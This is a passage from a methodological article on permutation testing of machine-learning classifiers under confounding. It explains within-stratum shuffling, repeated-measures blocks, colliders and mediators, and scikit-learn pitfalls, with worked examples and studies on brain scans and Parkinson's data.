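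Their example is a model that predicts a depression score from brain scans when some of the patients take a drug that affects the brain. If the drug relieves depression, patients who take it will have lower scores in the clinic as well as in the sample, so traces of the drug in a scan help the model predict the score, and removing them could make its predictions worse. If the drug changes the brain but does nothing for depression, any correlation between taking it and the score is an accident of how the patients were recruited, and a model that relies on it will do badly in the clinic.

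A sample can also be biased because an association that exists in the population is missing, weaker or reversed in the sample. Suppose researchers recruit equal numbers of ill and healthy people at every age, although illness becomes more common with age. Their sample is well suited to testing the conditional null, but accuracy in it poorly predicts accuracy in the clinic. Cross-validation doesn't fix this, as Rao and colleagues point out, because the test cases come from the same biased sample as the training cases.

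### Both links must be present

Let X be everything the classifier receives, Y the outcome and C the confounder. If the cases are independent draws from one population and C is independent of X or of Y, then free shuffling is an exact test of the conditional null.

The proof takes a few lines. Under the conditional null, X and Y are independent among cases with the same value of C, so

P(x, y) = Σ P(c) × P(x | c) × P(y | c)

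where the sum runs over the values of C. If C is independent of X, then P(x | c) equals P(x) for every c, and we can move it outside the sum. What remains inside adds up to P(y), so P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y). If C is independent of Y instead, the same argument works with X and Y exchanged. Either way, the marginal null holds, and free shuffling is exact for the marginal null.

Free shuffling can therefore fail only if C is linked to both X and Y. When C has two values, coded 0 and 1, having both links guarantees that the marginal null is false, because

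P(x, y) − P(x) × P(y) = P(C=1) × P(C=0) × [P(x | 1) − P(x | 0)] × [P(y | 1) − P(y | 0)]

and the product is zero only if one of the brackets is zero. In the 400-person data, the formula gives 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.12 for a positive answer and a positive outcome, which is the covariance found earlier.

When a confounder has more than two values, free shuffling can be valid even if the confounder is linked to both the data and the labels. Suppose four clinics contribute equal numbers of people. Clinics 1 and 2 have old scanners and clinics 3 and 4 have new ones, while clinics 1 and 3 see mostly ill people and clinics 2 and 4 mostly healthy ones. The clinic predicts both the look of a scan and the diagnosis. But the mix of ill and healthy people is the same for old and new scanners, so the look of a scan doesn't predict the diagnosis, though real data are rarely this balanced.

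X has to include all the classifier's inputs. If the confounder C is one of them, X can't be independent of C, so freely shuffling the outcomes Y is safe only if C is independent of Y.

Researchers often don't know whether both links exist, and the answer can differ between comparisons in the same study. Ai and Niu give examples from genomics. Technical factors confound some perturbation-gene pairs but not necessarily others. When researchers pool gut bacteria samples from several studies, the study a sample came from confounds the link with disease more for some bacteria than for others. An analyst who runs thousands of tests can't justify free shuffling for all of them by checking a few.

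### Random assignment and recruitment

If an experimenter assigns the outcome at random, as with the loud and soft sounds, it is independent of everything already fixed at that point, including variables that nobody recorded. None of those variables can confound the test, so free shuffling is valid provided that the experimenter's randomisation was equally likely to produce every shuffled order.

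Any one randomized experiment can still be unbalanced by chance. *The risks and rewards of covariate adjustment in randomized trials* (Kahan, Jairath and colleagues, 2014) describes a trial of treatments for fluid around the lungs. Patients who received the drug combination started with larger collections of fluid than the placebo group, averaging 47 versus 39 on the trial's scale. Adjusting for the starting size changed the estimated effect on the change in size from −12.3 to −7.6. Such an imbalance doesn't make a permutation test invalid, because the 5% error rate already allows for unlucky allocations, but it adds noise that the analyst could have removed by adjusting.

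Without random assignment, the analyst has to ask how people entered the sample. If a covariate is unrelated to the outcome in the population, any association between them in a random sample is due to chance. Free shuffling is then valid even if the covariate strongly affects the features.

Selective recruitment can create a link that the population doesn't have. Rao and colleagues did this on purpose, starting with 400 people in whom gender had no significant association with the score on a 30-point test of memory and thinking. They drew training sets of 100 from this group, favouring men more strongly as the score rose, until men scored significantly higher than women in every set. Researchers do something similar by accident when they recruit patients from a memory clinic and controls from university staff.

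### Matched samples

Matching removes the link between confounder and outcome by selecting people so that the ill and the healthy have the same distribution of the confounder. In the 400-person data, the researcher could keep 40 ill and 40 healthy people from each group, but would lose the other 240 people. Matching also becomes harder as the number of confounders grows.

Suppose instead that the researcher recruits 400 new people, 200 with C and 200 without, and ensures that exactly half of each group is ill. The classifier still gives a positive answer to 180 people with C and 20 without, and it still has no information about illness beyond C. Both kinds of shuffling now give a null distribution centred on 50%, but free shuffling gives a wider one. When half of the people are ill, the variance of the shuffled accuracy is close to f(1 − f)/N, where f is the share of positive answers and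 N is the number of people. For free shuffling, f is 0.5, so the standard deviation is √(0.25/400), or 2.5 points. For shuffling within groups, f is 0.9 in one group and 0.1 in the other, so f(1 − f) is 0.09 in both and the standard deviation is √(0.09/400), or 1.5 points.

The null distribution from free shuffling is too wide because it includes variation that matching rules out. In a random sample, the number of ill people with C would vary by chance, and so would the accuracy of a classifier that follows C. Matching fixes that number at 100, but a free shuffle lets it vary again. The proof in the previous section doesn't apply here because it assumed independent draws, and matching makes the cases dependent.

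Free shuffling is therefore conservative here. A test at the 5% level needs an accuracy of at least 54.5%, which a classifier that only follows C reaches in about 0.2% of matched samples. The test also misses real signals, since an accuracy of 54% gives a p-value of about 0.07 with free shuffling but 0.006 with shuffling within groups. Whenever the same share of each group is ill, the free null is about as wide as the within-group null or wider, because the average of f(1 − f) over the groups can't exceed its value at the overall share.

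Other tests that ignore balancing also lose power. *Comparing paired vs non-paired statistical methods of analyses* simulated 20 scenarios in which a treatment had no effect and treated people were matched to similar untreated ones. At a stated level of 5%, a chi-squared test, which treats the two groups as independent, had a type I error rate below 4% in 14 of the 20 scenarios. The error rate of McNemar's test, which uses the pairs, never fell below 4%. In the lung trial, which balanced its arms on three factors, Kahan and colleagues report that an analysis ignoring those factors had an error rate of about 2.6% and power of 59%, while an analysis that used them had power of 80%. *Analysis methods for covariate-constrained cluster randomized trials with time-to-event outcomes* simulated trials that randomise whole clusters of people, and found permutation tests overly conservative when the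 design balanced covariates and the analysis left them out.

The obvious remedy is to shuffle outcomes only within matched pairs or sets, but this also requires assumptions. All such shuffles are equally likely if there is no unobserved confounding and matched people have exactly the same covariates, or at least the same probability of treatment (*Covariate-adaptive randomization inference in matched designs*, 2022). If most patients are older than their matched controls, for example 74 versus 70, the older person in a pair is more likely to be the ill one, so the two labels are not interchangeable.

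*Re-evaluating the impact of hormone replacement therapy on heart disease* (2024) adds that shuffling within pairs assumes the pairs would be the same under different labels. Matching software uses the treatment labels to form pairs, so other labels might have produced different pairs. After allowing for this, the researchers found much less evidence than standard methods give that the therapy affects heart disease in the broad population, but they confirmed that its effects differ with the age at which women start it.

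### Checks to run before choosing a shuffle

Given the two-link condition, the analyst should first predict the outcome from the covariate alone, which gave 80% accuracy in the 400-person data. If the covariate did no better than guessing in a large sample, free shuffling would be safe, or conservative if the sample was matched.

The next step is to predict the covariate from the classifier's output. In the 400-person data, the output is positive with C or negative without it for 360 people, or 90%. Both links are present, so free shuffling is not a valid test of the conditional null. If the analyst plans to retrain the classifier on every shuffle, it is safer to train a separate model to predict the covariate from the features, because a retrained classifier may use a link that the current one ignores.

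Finally, the analyst can compute the score separately within each group. AUC is easier to compare across groups than accuracy, because its chance level is 0.5 regardless of the share of ill people. For yes-or-no answers, AUC is the average of the share of ill people who get a positive answer and the share of healthy people who get a negative one. The table shows the results of these checks for four classifiers from the earlier examples. In all four cases, the covariate alone predicts the outcome with 80% accuracy.

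| Classifier | Accuracy in predicting C from its answers | AUC, everyone together | AUC within each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows C only | 90% | 0.74 | 0.50 |
| Follows C, with real signal added | 90% | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| Masked signal | 70% | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Detects the disease only | 74% | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The classifier in the last row makes no direct use of C, but its answers predict C fairly well because C and the disease are associated. A high figure in this column is a reason to avoid free shuffling, but it isn't proof that the classifier has learned the confounder.

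*Using permutations to assess confounding in machine learning applications for digital health* (2018) turns this kind of check into a formal test. It compares the average score from within-group shuffling with the distribution of scores from free shuffling. If the classifier has not learned the confounding signal, the two kinds of shuffling should produce the same distribution. But the average becomes more precise as the analyst runs more shuffles. With 10,000 shuffles and a standard deviation of 2.5 points, the standard error is 0.025 points, so a trivial shift of 0.1 points would look highly significant. The paper avoids this by computing the p-value with the number of test cases instead of the number of shuffles. The test can also flag a classifier that detects only the disease, because detecting the disease also shifts the within-group null, as shown earlier.

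### What a reassuring check leaves open

A non-significant association between a covariate and the outcome is weak evidence that the two are unrelated. Rao and colleagues treated gender as unrelated to the memory score (p = 0.45) and scanning site as unrelated to age (p = 0.77) because the p-values were high. The memory scores had a standard deviation of 3.3, so with 400 people a p-value of 0.45 is compatible with a true difference between men and women of up to about 0.9 points.

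A link between C and illness can make free shuffling invalid even when it is too weak to detect reliably. Suppose 55% of people with C and 45% of people without it are ill, the classifier follows C as before, and a sample contains 200 people of each kind. By a normal approximation, a test of the link at the 5% level will miss it about half the time. The classifier's expected accuracy is 54%, and free shuffling rejects the true conditional null in nearly half of all samples. Even if the analyst uses free shuffling only when the link is not significant, it rejects in roughly one such sample in six, about three times the stated 5% rate.

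It is better to decide from background knowledge which covariates matter and to hold them fixed whatever the check shows. Kahan and colleagues warn that choosing covariates by looking at the trial data often distorts error rates, and they cite reviews in which 16% to 31% of trials did so. In their simulations, adding three irrelevant covariates to the analysis lowered power from 80% by at most 1.5 percentage points. Those analyses used regression, and shuffling within strata can reduce power more when the strata are small.

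No check or shuffle can account for a confounder that nobody measured. If the researchers hadn't recorded C, they would see only that 148 of the 200 people with a positive answer were ill, as were 52 of the 200 with a negative answer. A classifier that detects the disease itself with 74% accuracy, in people with and without C, could produce the same counts. A permutation test uses only the recorded data, so it would give both classifiers the same p-value. Rao and colleagues expect hidden confounds in almost any imaging study and found a possible one in their own. Age was correlated with the memory score in their 400 people and in five of the eight training sets meant to be unbiased, but in none of the biased ones. They could see this because they had recorded age. When a possible confounder hasn't been recorded, the remedies are to randomise, record more, or draw a weaker conclusion.

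### Variables that should not be held fixed

Holding an additional variable fixed can create an association that was absent or hide a real one, depending on how the variable came about.

A collider is a variable that both the features and the outcome affect. Suppose blood pressure is unrelated to a certain kidney disease, and 400 people fall into four groups of 100: high pressure and ill, high and healthy, low and ill, low and healthy. A classifier that labels everyone with high pressure as ill is right for 200 of the 400, and free shuffling gives a p-value of about 0.54.

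Now suppose a clinic treats people who have low blood pressure or the disease, and the analyst shuffles separately among people who attend it and people who don't. The 300 who attend include everyone except healthy people with high pressure, so every attendee with high pressure is ill. Shuffling within the clinic breaks this pattern, and the null distribution is centred on 33%, with a standard deviation of 1.9 points. The real accuracy of 50% is more than eight standard deviations above that, so the analyst would report strong evidence for a useless classifier. Recruiting only from the clinic would have the same effect, and then free shuffling would also reject the null hypothesis.

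A mediator is a variable through which the real effect occurs. Parkinson's disease slows movement, and slow movement changes how someone taps on a phone. Suppose an app predicts the disease from tapping, and C in the 400-person data now stands for slow movement. The counts don't change, so shuffling within groups still gives a p-value of about 0.57. But it would be wrong to conclude that the app can't detect Parkinson's, since it detects the disease by the slowness the disease causes. Shuffling within groups tests whether tapping reveals the disease among equally slow people, which may be worth asking but is a different question.

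The counts are identical whether C is old age or slow movement, so an analyst cannot use any statistic computed from them to tell a confounder from a mediator. The analyst has to know what causes what. Age is usually safe to hold fixed because neither a scan nor a disease can change it. Medication, severity and hospital stays need more thought, since they often result from the disease. Scanning site could be a confounder or a mediator, because a hospital may send its sickest patients to its best scanner.

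### Repeated recordings from the same person

Even without a confounder, free shuffling fails if the cases depend on one another in a way that the shuffle destroys. Repeated recordings are the most common cause of this dependence.

Suppose a study has 50 recordings from each of 20 people, 10 of whom are ill. A classifier trained on other people gives the same answer for all 50 recordings of a person. It answers "ill" for 10 people and is right for 12 of the 20, an accuracy of 60%. Shuffling the 1,000 labels freely gives a null distribution with a standard deviation of 1.6 percentage points, which puts 60% more than six standard deviations above chance. Shuffling the diagnoses among the 20 people, so that each person's recordings share a label, gives a standard deviation of 11.5 points and a p-value of 0.33. The extra recordings add no evidence about whether the classifier works on new people.

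The problem is worse if the training and test data both include recordings from the same person, because the classifier can then recognise the person instead of the disease. Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting the impact of subject characteristics on machine learning-based diagnostic applications*, measured this with phone recordings of people with and without Parkinson's disease. They split the recordings at random between training and testing, gave all of each person's recordings the same shuffled diagnosis, and retrained the classifier. The shuffled diagnoses were unrelated to the disease, so the classifier could score above chance only by recognising people.

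With voice recordings from 22 people, the null distribution was centred on an AUC of 0.95 and the real AUC fell in the middle of it, so the classifier had learned to recognise voices and little or nothing about the disease. With tapping data from 22 people, the real AUC fell in the tail of the null, so that classifier had also picked up some signal of the disease. The null distributions shifted to lower AUCs as the number of people grew, because more people are harder to tell apart. *Identifying the signature of prospective motor control in children with autism* found that classifiers trained on such a split could identify individual participants with perfect accuracy.

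Chaibub Neto and colleagues cite a literature review that found this way of splitting data in 28 of 62 papers, and they recommend putting all of a person's recordings on the same side of the split. This stops the classifier from gaining accuracy by recognizing people, but the analyst still has to shuffle by person, as the example with 20 people shows.

### Exchangeability blocks

*Permutation inference for the general linear model* (Winkler, Ridgway and colleagues, 2014) gives a general method for dependent data. The analyst divides the observations into exchangeability blocks, such as all the scans from one person. Within-block shuffling rearranges observations only inside their own block, while whole-block shuffling moves each block as a unit and keeps its observations in order.

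Within-block shuffling is appropriate when every pair of observations in a block is related in the same way. The blocks can differ in size. Whole-block shuffling is for data in which the relationships vary within a block but follow the same pattern in every block. For example, if every patient has scans at the start, after a month and after a year, the first two scans will probably resemble each other more than either resembles the last. An analyst can't swap scans within a patient, but can exchange complete sets of three between patients. The blocks must then be the same size, with their observations in the same order.

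The shuffle also has to break the relationship under test. Shuffling labels within each person can't do this for a diagnosis, because all of a person's recordings have the same label, so the analyst has to shuffle the labels between people, keeping each person's recordings together. When the outcome varies within each person, the analyst can shuffle labels within people. *Detecting sleep deprivation from running biomechanics using machine learning classification* tried to tell rested from sleep-deprived runners. For each shuffle, the researchers tossed one coin per runner to decide whether to swap the two labels on all of that runner's recordings, which kept recordings made under the same condition together.

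Restricting the shuffle reduces the number of possible orders. With 24 recordings from six people, four each, free shuffling allows 24! orders, about 6 × 10²³. Within-block shuffling allows (4!)⁶, about 191 million, and whole-block shuffling allows 6!, or 720. If three of the six people are ill, the smallest p-value whole-block shuffling can give is 0.05, as in the six-item example, however many recordings each person makes.

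Shuffling within the strata of a confounder is the same as shuffling within blocks, with the strata as the blocks. Scanning sites are often both a confounder and a source of dependence, and shuffling within sites handles both if every site has ill and healthy people. If one site scanned all the patients and another scanned all the controls, shuffling within sites never changes the labels, so p is 1. No permutation scheme can separate the effect of the disease from the effect of the site in that design.

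### Time order and families

Measurements made close together in time tend to be alike, because instruments drift and people get tired. If the outcome also comes in runs, such as ten minutes of one task followed by ten of another, a classifier can score well by detecting when each recording was made. Free shuffling breaks up the runs, so the shuffled outcomes no longer line up with the drift. Winkler and colleagues note that series of brain images from a single person violate exchangeability for this reason. *Increasing the reliability of data analysis of functional magnetic resonance imaging* instead permutes whole blocks of adjacent measurements, which need to be only approximately exchangeable. If an experimenter randomised the order of ten blocks, five for each task, the analyst can shuffle the ten block labels, which gives 252 possible orders. If all the blocks of one task came first,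 the effects of time and task can't be separated.

Relatives are another source of dependence, and families are often too varied for a single level of blocks. Winkler, Webster and colleagues (2015), in *Multi-level block permutation*, arrange the data as a tree, with families as branches and their members as smaller branches. The analyst may swap two branches only if they have the same size and the same internal pattern of dependence. Identical twins can swap with each other, and one identical pair can swap with another, but a pair of identical twins can't swap with two ordinary siblings, who resemble each other less. *Longitudinal changes of ADHD symptoms in association with white matter microstructure* used this method on a sample that included siblings, shuffling within families and between families of the same size.

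Analysts can also model the dependence instead of preserving it. *Fast and powerful genome wide association of dense genetic data* (Ganjgahi, Winkler and colleagues, 2018) used a mixed model, a regression that allows for how closely people are related, in genetic studies of brain images. In its simulations, free shuffling and shuffling within blocks both kept the false positive rate at 5%, and free shuffling was slightly more powerful. But the simulated data followed the model, so the result supports free shuffling only when the analyst has modelled the relatedness correctly. Restricted shuffling requires the analyst to know which observations are dependent, but not how strongly.

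## Shuffling outcomes within levels of the confounder

Within-stratum shuffling is the simplest valid test of the conditional null when a confounder is linked to both the features and the outcome. The 400-person examples applied it by calculation to an already trained classifier. The method also works when the analyst retrains the classifier on every shuffle, and it works for any confounder with a few discrete values, such as sex, hospital or broad age group.

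### The procedure

The algorithm below follows Chaibub Neto (2018), in *Using permutations to detect, quantify and correct for confounding in machine learning*.

1. Sort the cases into strata, one for each value of the confounder.
2. Split the cases into a training set and a test set. Train the classifier on the real training outcomes and compute its score on the test set.
3. In each stratum, shuffle the outcomes of the training cases among themselves, and separately shuffle the outcomes of the test cases among themselves. Every case keeps its own features and its own value of the confounder.
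4. Retrain the classifier on the shuffled training outcomes and score it against the shuffled test outcomes.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 many times, and compute the p-value with the same formula as in free shuffling.

Chaibub Neto's p-value leaves out the 1s in that formula, so anyone copying the algorithm from the paper should add them. With two or more confounders, each combination of values is its own stratum, so three age groups and two sexes make six strata.

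The test depends on the retrained classifier still being able to learn the confounder. Suppose the training set has the same proportions as the 400-person data. After any within-stratum shuffle, 80% of the people with C are still ill, so a classifier that can infer C from the features will learn to predict that those people are ill, and it will be right about most of them in the test set. Its scores on the shuffled data therefore show how well it can do from the confounder alone. A free shuffle would also break the link between C and illness, leaving the classifier nothing to learn.

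If the classifier is already trained on other cases, the analyst can skip the retraining and shuffle only the test outcomes within strata. The reasons for choosing whether to retrain are the same as in free shuffling.

### Why the test is exact

Under the conditional null, a person's chance of being ill depends on their stratum and on nothing else in the data. In symbols, P(y | x, c) = P(y | c). If the cases are independent, the probability of a complete list of outcomes, given everyone's features and confounder values, is therefore

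P(y₁, …, yₙ | all x, all c) = P(y₁ | c₁) × P(y₂ | c₂) × … × P(yₙ | cₙ)

Shuffling within strata exchanges outcomes only between cases with the same c. This reorders the factors in the product without changing them, so every arrangement that a within-stratum shuffle can produce has the same probability as the real one.

Suppose 80% of people with C and 20% of the rest are ill. In a sample of 200 people with C and 200 without, any list of outcomes with 160 ill in the first group and 40 in the second has probability 0.8³²⁰ × 0.2⁸⁰. A typical free shuffle puts 100 ill people in each group, and such a list has probability 0.8²⁰⁰ × 0.2²⁰⁰. The first list is 4¹²⁰ (about 10⁷²) times as probable as the second, but free shuffling treats them as equally likely.

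The last requirement is that the permutations form a group. Within-stratum permutations do, because each outcome stays in its stratum when nothing is moved, when a within-stratum permutation is undone, and when two are performed in succession. Hemerik and Goeman's proof then applies, so the test is exact for the conditional null at any sample size, with any classifier and any score. The features and the confounder are fixed at their observed values, so the proof requires no model of how the confounder affects the features or the outcome.

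The proof also covers shuffling training and test cases separately, with women in the training set and women in the test set counted as two strata. If the analyst splits the data at random, shuffling women's outcomes across both sets is equally valid. If the outcome depends on the confounder differently in the two sets, only separate shuffling is valid, because P(y | c) for women then differs between the sets.

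Shuffling within strata still requires two assumptions. The first is that outcomes are exchangeable within each stratum, so repeated recordings of one person can't be treated as separate cases. The second is that everyone in a stratum has the same value of the confounder, or at least the same chance of being ill under the null. A stratum of people aged 45 to 65 meets the second assumption only roughly.

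### Results with brain scans

Rao and colleagues used the test on two collections of brain scans. They believed that nobody had proposed it for predictive models before, although textbooks already described restricted permutations for other purposes. They shuffled scores on the 30-point memory test within gender in one collection, and ages within hospital in the other. The confound was associated with the target only in their training samples, so they had to shuffle the training and test sets separately.

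Each analysis used 500 orderings, including the real one, so the smallest possible p-value was 0.002. The measure was mean squared error, for which lower is better. The study compared four kinds of model: one trained on the images alone, one trained on images with the confound's linear effect removed, one that took the confound as an extra input, and one that gave more weight to underrepresented kinds of training cases.

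| | Memory score | Age |
|---|---|---|
| Confound, held fixed in the shuffle | Gender | Hospital |
| People in the two test halves together | 400 | 272 |
| Features per scan | 157,026 | 210,539 |
| Error of the four models, biased training | 7.94 to 8.43 | 29.91 to 31.66 |
| Error from predicting the average for everyone | about 11.0 | about 66.3 |
| p-values | all below 0.05 | all below 0.05 |

The last error row is the square of the standard deviations that Rao and colleagues report, 3.32 points for the memory score and 8.14 years for age. Compared with those errors, the scans were moderately useful for predicting the memory score and more useful for age. The models also did better than the within-stratum baseline when the training samples were unbiased, and when the two genders or hospitals counted equally in the error.

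These results reject the conditional null, but the design limits what they can show about confounding. Gender was unrelated to the memory score in the test samples, so a model that had learned "men score higher" would have gained nothing by it and would probably have done slightly worse than a model that had learned nothing. Within-gender shuffling leaves that misleading association in the training data, which suggests that its baseline was, if anything, a little easier to beat than the baseline from free shuffling. The test also held only gender fixed, so part of the models' success may come from age, the possible hidden confound mentioned earlier.

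### Error rates and power in simulations

Chaibub Neto pointed out that Rao and colleagues had not measured how often the test gives false alarms or misses real signals, and ran simulations to find out. Each simulated person had a disease status, a binary confounder and ten features. Every feature had a mean of zero, plus β if the person had the disease and plus θ if they had the confounder, so β set the strength of the real signal and θ the strength of the confounder's effect.

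The three simulated cases described earlier came from this model. In the case with both strong confounding and a real signal, none of the 10,000 shuffles matched the observed AUC. In the case without confounding, the observed AUC was above 0.8, and the null distribution was centred on 0.5.

Chaibub Neto simulated 1,000 datasets in each of four settings, with and without a real signal and with and without confounding, to measure the test's error rate and power. Each dataset had 200 to 600 people. In the confounded settings, disease and confounder agreed for roughly 80% to 90% of people, which is stronger confounding than many studies will face. When there was no real signal, the error rate stayed close to the significance level, for all levels from 0 to 1, with or without confounding. When there was a signal, the test had good power with or without confounding, averaged over signals from weak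 (β = 0.1) to strong (β = 1).

Because the test is exact, any correct implementation would give error rates like these. The power results are more informative, but they come from a favourable case, a binary confounder with two large strata. Power can be much lower when the same number of people is spread over dozens of small strata.

### Two applications to real data

*Using permutations to assess confounding in machine learning applications for digital health*, the workshop paper that introduced the formal test for confounding, also applied within-stratum shuffling to real patients. The task was to detect Parkinson's disease from 30-second recordings made by participants' phones as they walked. Participants enrolled themselves, and those with the disease were usually older than those without. The researchers formed six strata from sex and three age groups. The test set had 331 people with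 the disease and 1,255 without.

The within-stratum null was centred near an AUC of 0.7 for both logistic regression and a random forest, and the observed AUCs were above 0.81. A free null would have been centred on 0.5, so age and sex alone were enough to produce nearly two thirds of the apparent gain over guessing. Both classifiers still beat the within-stratum baseline by roughly nine standard deviations, estimated from the figures in *Using permutations to assess confounding in machine learning applications for digital health*. But the age groups were broad, with the oldest running from 66 to 99, so age differences within groups could explain some of that margin.

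The researchers then matched patients and controls on age and sex and repeated the test. The null distribution moved to 0.5, as it should, but was much wider because matching had discarded so many people. Shuffling within strata kept everyone, which is its main practical advantage over matching, but it doesn't stop the classifier from learning the confounder.

*Building compositional tasks with shared neural subspaces*, from November 2025, uses this method in a designed experiment. Monkeys sorted images by colour or by shape and answered with an eye movement while the researchers recorded neurons in five brain regions. The researchers trained classifiers to read the colour, the shape or the movement from the neural activity. To test each classifier, they shuffled the labels of the training trials 1,000 times within the matched sets of trials described earlier, and counted the real result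 as the 1,001st. In the lateral prefrontal cortex, classifiers could read the colour category starting about 80 milliseconds after the image appeared (p < 0.001).

Two details of that procedure are worth copying. The classifiers combined neurons from many recording sessions, and the researchers gave all the neurons from one session the same shuffled labels, which preserved the correlations between neurons that fired in the same trials. They also left the test labels alone, which is valid because shuffles of the training labels within strata form a group. Because they had already balanced the trials, the restricted shuffle could do little to the centre of the null distribution and, as with matched samples, mainly affects its width.

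### The cost in resolution

Restricting the shuffle reduces the number of possible arrangements. Chaibub Neto illustrates the scheme with 16 cases in two strata, one with 4 positives among 7 cases and the other with 2 positives among 9. There are 35 ways to place the positives in the first stratum and 36 in the second, so shuffling within strata can produce 35 × 36 = 1,260 arrangements. Freely shuffling the 6 positives among all 16 cases can produce 8,008.

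The smallest possible p-value is 1 divided by the number of arrangements. As in the six-item example, running more random shuffles doesn't lower it.

| Data | Free arrangements | Within-stratum arrangements | Smallest p within strata |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 cases, the two strata above | 8,008 | 1,260 | 0.0008 |
| 5 pairs, one ill person in each | 252 | 32 | 0.031 |
| 4 pairs, one ill person in each | 70 | 16 | 0.0625 |
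| 10 ill people at one site, 10 healthy at another | 184,756 | 1 | 1 |

With four pairs, a test at the 5% level can never reject the null hypothesis, however accurate the classifier is. Accuracy also takes only a few distinct values in small samples, so many arrangements have the same score, and each one that ties with the real score increases the p-value.

A stratum in which everyone has the same outcome contributes nothing to the test, because shuffling its outcomes doesn't change them. If the classifier is fixed, these cases add the same number of correct predictions to the real score and every shuffled score, so dropping them leaves the p-value for accuracy unchanged. They can still be useful for training. Analysts should report how many cases are in strata with both outcomes, since the total sample size can be misleading. If 240 of a study's 300 people are in one-outcome strata, the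 test is based on the other 60.

Strata with a lopsided mix of ill and healthy people lose information too, even when the number of arrangements is enormous. The loss shows up in the number of pairs, one ill person and one healthy, that a comparison can use. The 400-person data have 200 × 200 = 40,000 such pairs, but only 160 × 40 × 2 = 12,800 in which both people have the same value of C. If 95% of people with C and 5% of the others were ill, there would be only 190 × 10 × 2 = 3,800. The stronger the link between confounder and outcome, the fewer of these matched pairs the sample contains, and no method of analysis can add more.

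The analyst can merge small strata to get more possible shuffles, but this mixes people who differ on the confounder. The trade-off is mild for sex or hospital and severe for a continuous variable such as age.

### What the centre of the null does not measure

In the earlier example, the null was centred on 64.4% even though the classifier ignored C, so the centre can overstate how much the confounder contributes to the score. Chaibub Neto and colleagues derived the size of this error for linear models in their paper on causality-based tests.

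A path coefficient measures each effect as the number of standard deviations one variable moves when another moves by one standard deviation and the rest stay fixed. Suppose the confounder affects a feature with coefficient 0.5, the disease affects the same feature with coefficient 0.5, and the confounder is linked to the disease with coefficient 0.6. To find the association between two variables, we multiply the coefficients along each path that connects them and add up the products. The feature and the disease are connected directly (0.5) and through the confounder (0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30), so their total association is 0.80, and the confounder's true share of it is 0.30.

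The null is centred on the product of two associations, that of the feature with the confounder and that of the disease with the confounder. The feature is connected to the confounder directly (0.5) and through the disease (0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30), which makes 0.80. Multiplying by 0.6 gives a centre of 0.48. In general,

centre = (confounder → feature) × (link) + (disease → feature) × (link)²

and the second term, here 0.5 × 0.36 = 0.18, is the excess. An analyst who subtracted the centre from the total would credit the disease with 0.32 when its direct contribution is 0.50. If the confounder had no effect on the feature at all, the centre would still be 0.18.

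The test of the conditional null remains valid because the excess is proportional to the disease's own effect. When the disease has no effect on the features, the second term is zero and the centre equals the confounder's share. An inflated baseline can appear only when the null is false, so it can't cause a false rejection. It can reduce power somewhat, since the real score has to exceed a higher baseline.

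Ferrari, Retico and Bacciu (2019), in *Measuring the effects of confounders in medical supervised classification problems*, made the same criticism with a different argument. They pointed out that within-stratum shuffling gives many people back their own outcome. If half of the sample is ill, and 95% of the ill but only 5% of the healthy have some characteristic, then shuffling within strata of that characteristic leaves 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of people in each stratum with the outcome they had. A perfect detector of the disease would therefore be 90.5% accurate on the shuffled outcomes, even if the characteristic had no influence on the features. The corresponding figure for the 400-person data is 68%.

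To check this, Ferrari and colleagues simulated data with two features. One depended on the outcome, and the other was meant to depend on the second variable, but both values of that variable had the same effect, so it could not act as a confounder. If the average AUC under within-stratum shuffling measured confounding, it should have stayed at 0.5, but it rose steadily as the variable became more closely associated with the outcome. The formal test for confounding also gave false positives once the association was strong enough. They instead propose an index that measures how much the AUC changes when the analyst deliberately builds different amounts of bias into the training set.

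The same problem affects a correction that Chaibub Neto's 2018 paper recommends. It converts a confounded score into the score the classifier would supposedly have had without confounding:

corrected score = free mean + (observed score − within-stratum mean) × (free s.d. / within-stratum s.d.)

This moves the result onto the free scale while keeping it the same number of standard deviations above the null. In the walking data it turned AUCs above 0.81 into about 0.66. Two classifiers from the 400-person data show how far off the converted value can be. Each classifier's counts directly give the accuracy it would have if half of each group were ill.

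| Classifier | Observed accuracy | Corrected accuracy | Accuracy if half of each group were ill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows C, with real signal added | 82% | 66.6% | 62.5% |
| Detects the disease only | 90% | 86.4% | 90% |

The correction overstates the first classifier's performance and understates the second's. Both errors are moderate, and for the first classifier the corrected figure is a better guide than the uncorrected one. But the formula rescales a measure of statistical evidence, and there is no reason to expect the result to equal performance in an unconfounded population. Reporting the AUC within each stratum is simpler and gives the right answer for both classifiers, 0.63 and 0.90, as long as the strata are large enough for a stable estimate.

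To find out whether a classifier relies on the confounder, it is better to check whether its answers vary with the confounder among people with the same outcome. In the first 400-person dataset, the classifier labels as positive 144 of the 160 ill people with C (90%) and 4 of the 40 ill people without it (10%), so it is using C or something closely tied to it. The classifier that detects only the disease labels 90% of ill people as positive in both groups. An analyst can test the difference by shuffling the values of C among people with the same outcome. Chaibub Neto and colleagues build their 2019 tests on relations of this kind, using partial correlations. In phone walking data from 3,944 people, their tests showed that the classifier's scores varied with age among people with the same diagnosis.

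### Software traps in scikit-learn

Many researchers run permutation tests in Python with scikit-learn's *permutation_test_score*. It implements Ojala and Garriga's Test 1, so by default it shuffles outcomes freely, retrains the classifier with cross-validation on every shuffle, and adds 1 to both the numerator and denominator of the p-value. With the default of 100 shuffles, the smallest p-value it can return is 1/101, or 0.0099. The example in the documentation returns this minimum, printed as 0.010, for an accuracy of 0.81 against shuffled scores averaging about 0.5.

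The output doesn't show which shuffle the function used. If a paper reports "p = 0.0099, permutation test" from the default call, that p-value is for the marginal null, even if the confounder was recorded and the paper discusses it at length.

To shuffle within strata, the analyst passes the confounder through the `groups` argument, and the function exchanges outcomes only between samples with the same group label. If the analyst has also chosen a grouped cross-validation scheme, which keeps all members of a group on the same side of each split, the function uses the same labels to form the splits. Passing sex as the group label would then measure something different, because the classifier would be trained on one sex and tested on the other. With the default scheme for classifiers, `StratifiedKFold`, the labels restrict the shuffle but don't affect the splits. The "stratified" in its name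 refers to the outcome, which the scheme balances across the splits, and not to the confounder, which it ignores.

The two jobs will almost certainly conflict when the data contain repeated recordings. Passing each person's identifier as the group label lets the splitter keep all of that person's recordings on the same side of each split, as they should be. But it also restricts the shuffle to recordings from the same person, which all share one diagnosis, so the shuffle changes nothing.

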